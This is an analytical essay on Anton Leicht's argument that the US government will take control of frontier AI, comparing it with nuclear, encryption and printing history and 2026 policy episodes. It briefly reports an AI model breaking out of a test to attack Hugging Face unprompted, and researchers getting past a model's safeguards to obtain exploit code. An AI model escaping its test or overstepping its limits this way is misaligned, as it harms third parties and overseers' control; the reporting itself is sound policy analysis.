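# "Locked Down": Anton Leicht's argument that the US government will take control of frontier AI

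## What does the essay say?

Anton Leicht's August 2026 essay *Locked Down* is about the relationship between the United States government and the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence. Leicht argues that the government will put this technology under the control of national security officials, as states did with earlier powerful technologies. He thinks opponents cannot stop this but can still influence who gets control. He wants civilian agencies, Congress and outside experts to share that control, because he distrusts what the intelligence services or a president's political appointees would do with sole control.

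Leicht studies the political economy of AI as a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. Before that, according to Carnegie's profile *Anton Leicht*, he worked in parliament, government and public affairs in Germany and the EU. He has a master's degree in philosophy and public policy from the London School of Economics and has submitted a doctoral dissertation on democratic oversight of AI agents. The Roots of Progress Institute's page *Anton Leicht* places him in Berlin, and there he describes his subject as the politics that arise "when fast progress meets slow institutions". His newsletter, *Threading the Needle*, often takes the side of countries that must buy their AI from America. In the first half of 2026, its posts covered how these "middle powers" should import the best systems, whether American allies could poach a leading AI company,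 and why access would soon become scarce and selective.

The essay dates from 5 August 2026. In it, Leicht complains that the administration refused "just yesterday" to publish its framework for reviewing new AI models before release, and the refusal came on 4 August, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). In July, OpenAI had confirmed that its models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download, and Anthropic then confirmed three such intrusions by its own models.

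Leicht writes for people who work on AI policy outside government. He focuses mostly on two camps among them, the "safetyists", who fear what advanced AI could do, and the "accelerationists", who fear that regulators will hold it back. He assumes that both know the terms and the people involved.

### Terms, companies and agencies

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The frontier models relevant to the essay come from two San Francisco companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. As Anthropic explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the public version, Fable 5, runs behind classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for risky requests. When a classifier detects a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation (training one model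 on the outputs of a stronger one), an older, weaker model answers instead. Mythos 5 runs without some of these safeguards, and Anthropic at first supplied it only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, through a programme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI's counterpart was GPT-5.6, a series of three models. The largest, Sol, was the company's strongest yet at cybersecurity. None of these models is still the newest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successors Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is dated 1 September.

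All of these are closed models, meaning customers send requests to the company's servers and never get a copy of the model. With an open model, anyone can download, run and modify the weights, the numbers that make the model work. The difference matters a great deal to Leicht's argument because a company can keep a classifier in front of a closed model, but not in front of a copy that somebody else has downloaded.

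Leicht uses "securitisation" to mean the shift of a subject from ordinary politics and markets into the hands of national security officials. In an earlier essay, *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (March 2025), he treated it as a matter of degree, with the Manhattan Project and aircraft carriers at one end of the scale, energy production somewhere in the middle, and computers and the internet at the other end. Scholars often use the word more narrowly. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, define it as a way of talking that frames AI as a security issue and so justifies exceptional political treatment. Leicht cares more about who makes the decisions. By his definition, AI becomes more securitised whenever a decision about releasing a model passes from a company to an intelligence agency, even if no politician gives a speech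 about it. He calls the end state "lockdown", in which the government decides who may develop, release and use frontier models.

Two government bodies represent the alternatives. The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Department of War, is an intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and works mostly in secret. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small civilian testing body within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed in June 2025, according to NIST. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, which NIST says include Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It has also evaluated Chinese open models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It was still called CAISI when Leicht wrote, but by November 2026 its name had changed again, as NIST's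 *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows. The federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", a change that Terrill describes in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (2026).

### The argument in seven steps

Leicht does not number his claims, and they differ in kind. In order, they are:

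1. Frontier AI threatens the state's monopoly on force. (Partly a claim of fact, partly a forecast.)
2. Companies can offer only probabilistic assurances that their models will do no serious harm. (A claim of fact.)
3. Security officials will not accept such assurances. (A forecast.)
4. The state has the means to take control. (A claim of fact about the industry today, joined to a forecast that the companies will give way.)
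5. Control will grow crisis by crisis. (A forecast, drawn from the events of summer 2026.)
6. Control, once in place, can become permanent. (A forecast that depends on AI becoming far more powerful.)
7. Since nobody can prevent government control, the aim should be to distribute it. (A recommendation.)

The monopoly on force is the idea that only the state may use violence, or permit others to use it, within its territory. Leicht begins with the first nation states, which disarmed warlords and aristocrats, and says that later states kept the monopoly by absorbing each new weapon. He argues that nobody now controls frontier AI. His main evidence is the July attack on Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model broke out of a test and attacked the company without instruction. He expects the danger to grow more severe as developers apply to biology the techniques they perfected on software, and to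 spread as open models on consumer hardware gain today's frontier abilities. He acknowledges that the visible accidents so far have come from the most careful organisations, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, and that none has come from wide diffusion. His explanation is that only the careful organisations have had models this dangerous. That is plausible, but it means he has no example yet of the risk he expects to alarm governments most.

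His argument is stronger on what companies can promise. Anthropic says that it probably cannot rule out every universal jailbreak, an input that gets a model past its safeguards across many kinds of task. It aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. Outside testers in a paid bug hunt found none in more than 1,000 hours, but the UK institute made progress towards one in a short first trial. OpenAI likewise concedes in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that no single safeguard is enough against determined misuse. Leicht imagines an official asking whether a paying customer could find a jailbreak, whether a rival could distil the model through its public interface, and whether a spy could steal the weights from a data centre. An honest company can answer each question only with "probably not, or not quickly".

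Leicht says that officials will refuse a probabilistic assurance, and points to the agonising negotiations over Fable 5. But those negotiations ended with the administration satisfied by Anthropic's classifiers, which provide that kind of assurance. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 generally on 9 July, thirteen days after beginning a restricted preview. By August, officials had delayed closed models but then let them through. The forecast looks stronger for open models, since anyone who has the weights can train the guardrails out without a company noticing. Leicht also distinguishes between the two, expecting officials to face the hard questions first with open models and next with closed ones. The summer's events give the least support to his claim about closed models.

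Leicht argues that the state has the means to control AI, unlike some earlier technologies. The printing press spread because no authority of its time was strong enough to stop it, and the government failed to contain encryption software in the "Crypto Wars". AI depends on official goodwill because it needs enormous data centres and money from nervous investors. The government also needs the leading companies for its strategic edge and for the stock market. Leicht infers that the companies will accept a great deal of control to stay in the race. He adds that the current leading developer, Anthropic, takes security so seriously that it opposes government control only half-heartedly, and that the libertarians who would otherwise defend it dislike it.

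Leicht's most speculative claim is that government control of AI would be permanent. He makes it conditionally, for readers who already believe in truly powerful AI. A government with the best AI, he argues, could use it to watch developers who are catching up, pull further ahead of them, and track where advanced chips are made and what they do. Having control would therefore help the government keep it, whereas owning a printing press does not help a ruler stop other people from printing. Leicht gives no example of this happening and infers it from what such systems might be able to do.

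### Early game, mid game, late game

Leicht divides the process leading to lockdown into three stages. In the first, already under way when he wrote, the government has little formal authority, so officials tell the companies they would like a say in decisions that affect security. The companies comply, partly because they fear harsher measures and partly because their own products alarm them, and nobody finds out what would happen if one refused. For example, officials stopped Anthropic from widening access to Project Glasswing and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. OpenAI's announcement confirms that, at the government's request, it began with a small group of trusted partners (organisations allowed to use a model before its general release) and told officials who was taking part. OpenAI also objected to the arrangement becoming "the long-term default".

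The June export controls, which temporarily took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market, fit this picture of informal pressure less well because an export control is a legal power. Leicht reads them as an overreaction by officials who felt left out. He expects developers to conclude that nobody should ever again release a frontier model without asking first.

In the mid game, the requests become formal procedure. The basis is Executive Order 14409 of 2 June, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under it, the director of the NSA decides, with the help of classified tests, which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary,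 and the order expressly states that it does not authorise any licensing requirement. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) singles out the choice of an intelligence agency over a civilian body such as NIST. Leicht worries less about the order's wording than about the opportunity it creates. An agency that sees every model first can delay a release without forbidding it, by testing more slowly or taking longer to return calls.

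Leicht expects open models to face a different kind of pressure in this stage, through tighter rules on what the government may buy, private talks with the cloud companies that host the models, and vague talk of risk. Because the leading open models are Chinese, officials can describe them as dangerous, bad for American business and the product of espionage.

Leicht says little about the late game because, he argues, describing the worst versions might help to bring them about. He names three legal instruments: the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which govern exports of weapons; the Export Administration Regulations, which cover civilian goods with military uses; and the Defense Production Act, which lets a president direct private industry for national defence. He then invites readers to spend an afternoon working out, with these texts and a language model, how fast a president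 could turn a private AI company into something close to a government body. He does not answer the question himself, so this is the least argued part of the essay. He is more concrete about daily life under lockdown. Cloud companies would need permission before hosting a model, developers before releasing one, and multinationals before moving weights abroad. Permission would often be refused, and companies could seldom predict the decision.

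Events move from one stage to the next through what Leicht calls a ratchet. An incident frightens officials into a restriction that goes too far, critics protest, and the officials retreat part of the way, leaving a milder version in place. He thinks the public argument is a poor guide to who is winning. David Sacks, the investor who has advised President Trump on AI, loudly fought the first draft of the June order but gained only a short delay and a shorter review period. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had become involved because small banks were worried about cyberattacks. Leicht argues that officials like Bessent, who have no background in technology policy and little interest in it, make the decisions that last.

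### Optimistic fatalism

Leicht says he could have written two essays more provocative than this one. A libertarian would defend powerful AI for everyone, whatever the danger. A security hawk would treat full government control as the obvious outcome and call anyone who disagrees naive about where AI is heading. Leicht shares the libertarian's dislike of government control, and says he would accept much more misuse if more of the world could use the best models. But he agrees with the hawk that the risks are real and that the state will act on them.

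Leicht calls the position in between "optimistic fatalism". The fatalism is the belief that securitisation will happen. The optimism is the belief that it is good for somebody to take real security risks seriously, and that the form of the response is still open.

Leicht was less fatalistic in March 2025, when he argued that securitisation was not inevitable. Commercial AI was thriving on private money, the technology investors in Trump's coalition wanted the government to stay out, and the models of the time seemed to have modest military value. He allowed that an external shock could outweigh these factors, and several occurred in 2026. But he also warned that confident predictions of securitisation could be self-fulfilling, because companies and advocates would rush to adapt to them. He wrote that anyone who thought the trend unwise should stop calling it inevitable. *Locked Down* is open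 to the same objection. His best defence is that by August 2026 he was describing export controls and delayed releases that had already happened, whereas in 2025 he was responding to other people's forecasts.

His recommendation also depends on a judgment about officials' motives. Leicht admits that his measures would not survive a government able and determined to take full control, but he does not think he is dealing with one. In his account, many officials do not want to run AI policy and step in only because somebody must. For their sake, he proposes keeping civilian bodies such as CAISI involved, getting a law through Congress soon, and building up private evaluators who are better at testing models than the NSA. Reluctant officials could then point to someone else already doing the job.

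## Have states always taken control of powerful technologies?

Leicht bases his forecast on the claim that states have always taken control of powerful new technologies, citing tanks, missiles, surveillance and supercomputers. But states have taken control of only some powerful technologies, so much of the case for his forecast depends on whether AI resembles those.

### What states monopolised, and when

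The standard definition of the state's monopoly on force comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, he defined the state by its successful claim to a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in its territory. A state can meet this definition by controlling who may use force, without owning all the weapons. The United States meets it even though Americans own hundreds of millions of guns and private companies build the country's missiles.

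In *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (1994), the political scientist Janice Thomson distinguishes between who decides on the use of force and who owns the means. With a modern army, the state does both. A privateer was a private warship that a government commissioned to attack enemy shipping, so the state decided on the use of force but did not own the ship. Leicht's lockdown would look more like privateering than like an army, because companies would still own their models while officials decided who could use them.

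States took a long time to get even this far. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, the sociologist Charles Tilly (1985) described early modern kings who could not fight a war without the private armies of their lords, who were also their likeliest rivals. The Tudors broke up the English lords' bands of armed retainers and razed their fortresses. In France, Cardinal Richelieu began doing the same in the 1620s, but it took another half-century to succeed. Most European monarchs did not have permanent forces far stronger than any other in their territory until the later eighteenth century. Tilly acknowledged that his essay offered "no evidence worthy of the name", but he based it on years of historical work on France and its neighbours.

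In Tilly's account, rulers took men and castles away from their rivals, and new inventions had little to do with it. The economic historian Richard Bean had argued that the better cannon of the fifteenth century made small forts useless and so favoured large states. Tilly rejected this explanation because sieges with artillery and infantry became normal only in the next two centuries, and by then builders had designed fortifications that could withstand the guns. He did grant that the new fortifications were expensive, which helped states with more to tax. This supports a modest version of Leicht's claim, that costly weapons tend to end up with whoever can pay for them.

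States were even slower to take control of violence beyond their own borders. Mercenaries made up half of the Prussian army in the eighteenth century. The United States commissioned more than 2,500 privateers in its War of Independence. The Dutch East India Company's charter allowed it to make war, sign treaties and build fortresses, and the British East India Company came to rule most of India. Thomson dates the completion of the state monopoly on such violence to about 1900. She was surprised by how reluctant governments had been to establish it. They exploited private violence while it benefited them, then tried to regulate it, and banned it when regulation failed. Critics urged the state to assert its authority over the trading companies almost from the start, but it took two hundred years to do so.

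The East India Company is an awkward precedent for Leicht because it was a private firm with military power, and the British government tolerated it for as long as it was useful. But Thomson also gives a reason for state control that Leicht does not use. She argues that the pressure to disarm private actors came mainly from other governments, which began to hold each state responsible for violence that started on its territory. European powers gave up privateering in return for Britain no longer searching neutral ships for enemy goods. If an American company's model attacked a foreign government's networks, Washington would face the same kind of pressure.

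In Tilly's history, where ordinary people resisted vigorously, rulers conceded rights, courts of appeal and representative institutions, which limited what later rulers could do. This suggests that people who want to shape state control have some room to bargain. But war taxes seldom fell back to their old level after the peace, a pattern that Tilly noted others call a "ratchet effect".

Robert Trager's *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) dates broad efforts to control the peacetime spread of dangerous technologies to 1945. Earlier agreements mostly restricted what armies could do in war. The medieval Church tried to stop Christians from using projectile weapons on each other, and the Hague Convention of 1899 prohibited poison gas and expanding bullets. The long record that Leicht invokes is about disarming people, while the relevant record for controlling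 weapons technology is about eighty years old.

### Nuclear knowledge

Nuclear technology is the best case for Leicht, and scientists were the first to try to control it. Arvin Quist, in *Security Classification of Information*, recounts how the physicist Leo Szilard tried in February 1939 to persuade colleagues to withhold their results on nuclear fission. French researchers refused, and the attempt failed. In April 1940 a government committee on uranium declined to impose controls, and an admiral at the meeting suggested that the scientists censor themselves. By June the scientists had a review committee that held back sensitive papers. One of the withheld results showed that graphite would work well as a moderator, the material in a reactor that slows neutrons. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly, turned to heavy water instead and never got enough of it.

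After the war, the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* transferred the whole programme from the Army to a commission of five civilians. The commission owned all fissionable material in the country and every plant that could make enough of it for a bomb. Congress revoked existing patents on making such material or using it in weapons, compensated their holders, and barred new ones. It also created "restricted data", which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or generating power from it. Anyone who disclosed such data intending to injure the United States could face execution.

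Officials must normally decide to classify a document, but Quist explains that restricted data about atomic energy was "born classified", meaning secret from the moment somebody thought of it. This applied even to private citizens with no government money, so a physicist could work something out at home and have no legal right to keep the notes.

The government's full monopoly lasted eight years, until Congress allowed private companies to build and run reactors in 1954. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation*, attributes the change mostly to foreign rivalry. Officials feared that Britain or the Soviet Union would lead in civilian nuclear power and win over countries short of energy. American firms had also told Congress in 1953 that they could make no progress without access to the secret data. The government kept ownership of the fuel until a 1964 law let companies own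 that too. Leicht expects foreign competition to draw AI companies closer to the state, but in this case it led the government to loosen its control.

The government has kept its control over weapons knowledge, despite some embarrassments. In 1950 the commission persuaded *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb and destroy 3,000 printed copies. In 1979 a small magazine, *The Progressive*, refused a similar request, and the government got a court order to stop publication. The writer, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and no access to restricted data, according to Physics Today's *The Conundrums of Atomic Secrecy*. The government dropped the case after others published much the same information. Quist knew of no other case in which the government had sued a private party for refusing to comply.

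The secrecy has therefore depended largely on cooperation. Lack of material stopped private actors from building bombs, since a reader who understood Morland's article still had no plutonium. The Act also did not keep the bomb from a rival state for long, as the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. The Soviet test does not count against Leicht's claim, which is about private actors, but it matters for anyone who hopes that domestic control would also keep AI from China.

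### Patents and supercomputers

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 works on a smaller scale. If the head of a defence agency believes that publishing an invention would be "detrimental to the national security", the Patent Office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. Congress wrote the law during the Korean War and let orders stand until six months after the end of the national emergency, which lasted 27 years. The House Committee on Government Operations, in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), found that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate. The number of orders in force had risen from 3,435 in 1951 to 6,149 in 1958, then settled between 4,100 and 5,100.

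One of the committee's examples shows how such controls can outlive their purpose. In 1963 officials imposed a secrecy order on a patent application for radar-absorbing tiles, which a company called Conductron made for a military aircraft. The tiles were also classified, so the company couldn't throw them away, and by 1970 it had 27,000 pounds of scrap. The Air Force then declassified the tiles, but the secrecy order stayed in place until 1975.

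According to the Federation of American Scientists (2017), 5,784 orders were in effect at the end of fiscal 2017, and agencies renew most of them every year. The Federation counted 5,792 a year later. New orders are rare. Agencies issued 132 in fiscal 2017, including 39 on private inventors. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) gives a more recent figure of about 50 for every 600,000 applications a year. The power is permanent, but officials use it sparingly, and it covers only inventors who apply for a patent.

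Leicht lists supercomputers among the technologies that states locked down, but they do not belong on that list. American companies built them and sold them to oil firms, universities and weather services. The government controlled exports, requiring a licence for any machine above a set speed, but ordinary computers kept catching up with the limit. In 1994 the threshold for a supercomputer was 1.5 billion theoretical operations a second. In 1999 Apple found that its new desktop computer was fast enough to need a licence for some destinations. By 2002 exporters could ship machines capable of up to 190 billion operations a second to countries such as China and Russia without an individual licence. Buyers could also wire together many small machines that were each below the limit. The controls probably delayed some foreign weapons programmes, but they could not keep any given level of computing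 power from foreign buyers for more than a few years.

### The Crypto Wars

Leicht concedes that governments failed to control encryption. Encryption was the last software the public wanted that the American government tried to contain.

Encryption scrambles a message so that only somebody with the right key can read it. During the Cold War its main users were governments, and the United States listed it as a munition. Exporting it required a licence from the State Department, which consulted the NSA. This system worked while few civilians were interested in encryption. In the 1970s, academics published methods that let two strangers communicate secretly without first sharing a key. The agencies tried to respond with their existing powers. In 1978 officials used the Invention Secrecy Act to impose a secrecy order on George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had applied for a patent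 on an encryption device. They withdrew it within months, after he and his university protested.

By the 1990s shops and banks were moving onto the internet and needed strong encryption for ordinary customers. The export rules generally allowed only weak encryption, with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number an attacker must try, so a 128-bit key has roughly 300 trillion trillion times as many. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, had to produce a strong edition for Americans and a weak one for everyone else. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used idle workstations to break a message from the weak edition in about eight days.

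In 1993 the Clinton administration offered a compromise, the NSA-designed Clipper chip. It would encrypt telephone calls strongly, but two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves to listen. The scheme was voluntary, and officials hoped that government purchases would make it the standard. It satisfied almost nobody, because the cipher was secret, so outside experts could not examine it, and foreign customers had no reason to buy a telephone that the US government could tap. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could forge the data investigators needed to find the right key, and so keep the strong encryption while preventing the government from listening. The chip was defunct by 1996.

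Meanwhile, anyone could get strong encryption for free. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, had released a program called Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal investigators spent three years considering whether he had exported a munition without a licence, and closed the case in 1996 without charging him. The export rules did not cover printed books, so MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, which readers abroad could scan to rebuild the program.

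Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court. He wanted to publish a cipher he had written, and the government said he first had to register as an arms dealer and get a licence. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled that source code is speech under the First Amendment. She later ruled that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. A divided appeals panel agreed in 1999. The full court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the rehearing. Bernstein won in practice, but no higher court issued a final ruling that would bind officials in future cases.

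The government loosened its controls on encryption in steps. In late 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's rules, and let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to add a way for the authorities to recover keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. In January 2000 new rules allowed companies to sell mass-market encryption of any strength to most of the world after a single technical review. Programmers could publish open-source code after notifying the government.

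Leicht attributes the failure to the technology itself, which he says was too "mercurial" to grasp. Encryption was easy to copy, and foreigners could write it as well as Americans could, but this explains only about half of the failure. The government also faced software companies that were losing foreign sales, customers who needed the product, and a judge who thought the rules unconstitutional. Its defeat was not complete, however. After the NSA lost the power to restrict encryption, it looked for other ways to read messages. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described its secret efforts to weaken commercial encryption and the standards behind it.

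### The printing press

Leicht says printing spread because nobody was strong enough to stop it, which is a fair explanation for his example, the Holy Roman Empire. Its rulers did try to stop it. The archbishop of Mainz, where Gutenberg had worked, ordered censorship in the 1480s, and the Edict of Worms banned Luther's writings in 1521. But the Empire consisted of hundreds of territories, and a printer expelled from one city could set up in the next.

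England had a single crown and few printers, and the state controlled printing there far more effectively. Henry VIII required official approval for new books from 1538. In 1557 the crown granted the Stationers' Company, a London guild, a near-monopoly on printing and the power to search for illegal presses and destroy them. A decree of 1586 confined printing to London, apart from one press each at Oxford and Cambridge, and another in 1637 limited the number of master printers to about twenty. Trager dates the peacetime control of dangerous technologies to 1945, but he is referring to weapons, and England was restricting presses more than three centuries earlier.

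Smugglers evaded the controls by bringing in books from the Low Countries, and secret presses kept working. The controls collapsed in 1641, when Parliament abolished the court that enforced them and pamphlets flooded London. Two years later Parliament brought licensing back for its own purposes. The last licensing act expired in 1695 because the House of Commons declined to renew it. Members complained mostly about the Stationers' monopoly, intrusive searches and delays to trade, and said little about freedom of the press. Authors could still go to prison for seditious libel, and from 1712 newspapers paid a stamp tax.

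England controlled printing, imperfectly and with interruptions, for more than 150 years through a bargain in which a small industry policed itself in return for protection from competitors. Leicht expects AI companies to strike a similar bargain. Using the English case would have made his history stronger and less fatalistic, since the arrangement ended when legislators got tired of the monopoly it had created.

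### Which technologies stayed under control

Leicht's list of technologies that states took over is selective. Tanks and missiles began as military projects for military buyers, so states didn't have to take them from private owners. The list omits radio, aircraft, personal computers and the internet, although each was powerful and armies use them all. Governments license some of these and paid for the invention of others, but they left most of the use in private hands. Leicht names two exceptions and tries to explain them, but he doesn't give a rule, stated in advance, for telling which technologies a state will capture.

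The cases suggest three conditions: something physical that officials can hold, a small number of producers, and little civilian demand.

| Technology | What officials could hold | Producers | Civilian demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Fissionable material and the plants that make it | One government programme | None | Control still in force after 80 years |
| Nuclear power | Reactors and, until the 1960s, their fuel | A few utilities and suppliers | Modest at first | State monopoly until 1954, licensing since |
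| Patented inventions | The patent application | Many inventors | Usually small for military inventions | Thousands of orders in force, few new ones |
| Supercomputers | Machines leaving the country | A few American and Japanese firms | Growing fast | Limit on exports rose more than a hundredfold from 1994 to 2002 |
| Encryption | Nothing, once the code was public | Anyone who could program | Very large by the 1990s | Most controls gone by 2000 |
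| Printing in England | Presses and type | About twenty licensed masters | Large | Licensing from 1538 to 1695, with gaps |

Demand alone did not end state control, since the English wanted books and still had licensing for generations. A physical bottleneck seems to matter more. Control lasted for decades or longer where officials could seize a press or a stock of uranium, but where the product was a file, it failed within about ten years of the public wanting it. Six cases are too few to establish a general rule, and several of the entries are debatable. Still, Trager makes much the same distinction for autonomous weapons. He expects their software to spread easily by copying, though he sees some scope for restricting it. He thinks building the hardware for large swarms may need the resources of a bigger actor.

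AI resembles uranium enrichment in some ways and PGP in others. Very few companies can develop a frontier model, because it takes enormous data centres. Leicht is right that officials can control that stage, at least while advanced chips remain scarce. But a finished open model is a file, like PGP, and an American ban would not remove the copies already on foreign servers. Because the leading open models are Chinese, strict American rules could also put American AI companies at the disadvantage that American software companies faced in the 1990s, when foreign customers could buy strong encryption elsewhere. Bernstein's victory may help developers of open models less than it seems to, because Patel's reasoning concerned source code, which programmers read and write to exchange ideas, and people don't read a model's weights.

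The June order's classified threshold for cyber capability could run into the same problem as the supercomputer thresholds. If officials leave it where it is, ordinary models will pass it, as desktop computers passed the export limit. If they keep raising it, they will control only the newest models, and each capability will become unrestricted after a delay.

AI differs most from the bomb in its civilian demand. In 1946 Congress could take over the whole nuclear industry because there were no customers to object. The closer precedent is the system Congress created in 1954, under which private companies built and owned reactors, a federal commission licensed them, and weapon designs stayed secret. That system has lasted more than seventy years, but it has depended on an act of Congress and on fuel that nobody can copy.

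## Does each AI scare leave the government with more control?

Leicht expects government control of AI to arrive by a ratchet of overreach and partial retreat, whereas Congress gave the civilian nuclear industry its licensing system in a single act. He makes a weaker claim, that "something usually sticks" when officials retreat, and a stronger one, that every outside shock turns the ratchet "one more step".

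Five episodes from 2026 can be used to check both. A ratchet exists only if each episode leaves officials with some control they lacked before. That control could be a legal power, a promise from a company, or only a habit among companies of asking officials first. Leicht expects this added control to "remain on the books", a demanding standard that a habit would not meet.

### Project Glasswing

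Leicht's earliest example, given in half a sentence, is that Anthropic wanted to widen access to Project Glasswing and "was stopped". Press reports support this much. In early April Anthropic had given about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, the forerunner of Mythos 5, to look for security flaws in their own software. It then planned to add about 70 more. In *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*, Lowenkron and Anderson cited an anonymous administration official who said on 29 April that members of the administration had told the company they disagreed with the plan. Anthropic declined to comment.

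The officials had two reasons, misuse and computing power. The worry about misuse was fair, since a small group of unauthorised users had got into the model on the day Anthropic announced it. Officials also feared that Anthropic could not serve 120 organisations without slowing the model down for the government, and the NSA was already using it, as The Next Web reported in *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. So this was partly a dispute between a supplier and a large customer over capacity, which has little to do with the state's monopoly on force.

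Leicht leaves out what happened next. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced about 150 new partners, more than twice as many as the officials had opposed. They came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic described the expansion as the result of several weeks of work with its partners, the security industry and the US government. It did not say whether the officials had dropped their objection or what they had asked for in return.

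The government therefore delayed the expansion by about five weeks, and then a bigger one went ahead. Officials gained a say in who joined the programme, or at least a chance to comment. But a company that had chosen to restrict its own model for fear of cyberattacks would probably have consulted the government anyway, so the episode left the government with very little additional control, if any.

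### The export controls of June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. At 5:21 that Friday afternoon, it received an order from the Commerce Department to stop giving foreign nationals, including its own employees, access to either model, whether they were abroad or in the United States. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone, as it explained that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

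The order was an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it needs a licence to export a named item. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained that he gave no details of the danger. Anthropic later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

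Anthropic argued that this was a trivial leak. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese company, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the order did not keep this ability from Chinese intelligence, which could get it from a Chinese model. Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, but it added that researchers at CAISI had tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

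That fits poorly with what Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told Congress in July. Lawmakers asked him about a press report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Kessler answered that the letter was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. Asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). The same testers are unlikely to have found both that the safeguards were excellent and that the model was too dangerous for foreigners, unless officials were worried about something neither side has described.

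An administration official gave a simpler explanation in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 12 June, saying that the government sent the letter because it had failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Leicht writes that developers comply with informal requests and "never call the bluff". By the official's account, Anthropic refused one, and the government carried out its threat within days. The claim comes from one anonymous official, and Anthropic's timeline includes no such request. If the claim is true, it is better evidence for Leicht's view of state power than the compliance he describes, because it shows the government acting against a company that refused.

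The government retreated in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" while Fable 5 stayed off the market, even though Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Mythos 5 went to a short list of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers whom officials could approve by name, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

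The government's retreat looks more like the end of a negotiation than a defeat, though Leicht would say that critics had forced officials to back down. Anthropic did warn that applying the same standard to every company would stop all new frontier releases, and some European lawmakers said that Washington had shown it held a "kill switch" over their AI, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. But the official who spoke to Axios on the first day already expected the lockdown to last only until the government had hardened its own security, perhaps a few weeks. Officials also told Anthropic during the talks that they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their concerns.

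Anthropic gave up a good deal in that negotiation. It trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, at the price of more false alarms during ordinary programming. It also made four commitments:

- Government testers will get early access to any model that materially advances abilities relevant to national security, and to its safeguards, before a broad release.
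- Anthropic will quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its intelligence on attackers before publishing it.
- It will set aside staff and computing power for joint research with the government.
- It will work with the government and its competitors on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

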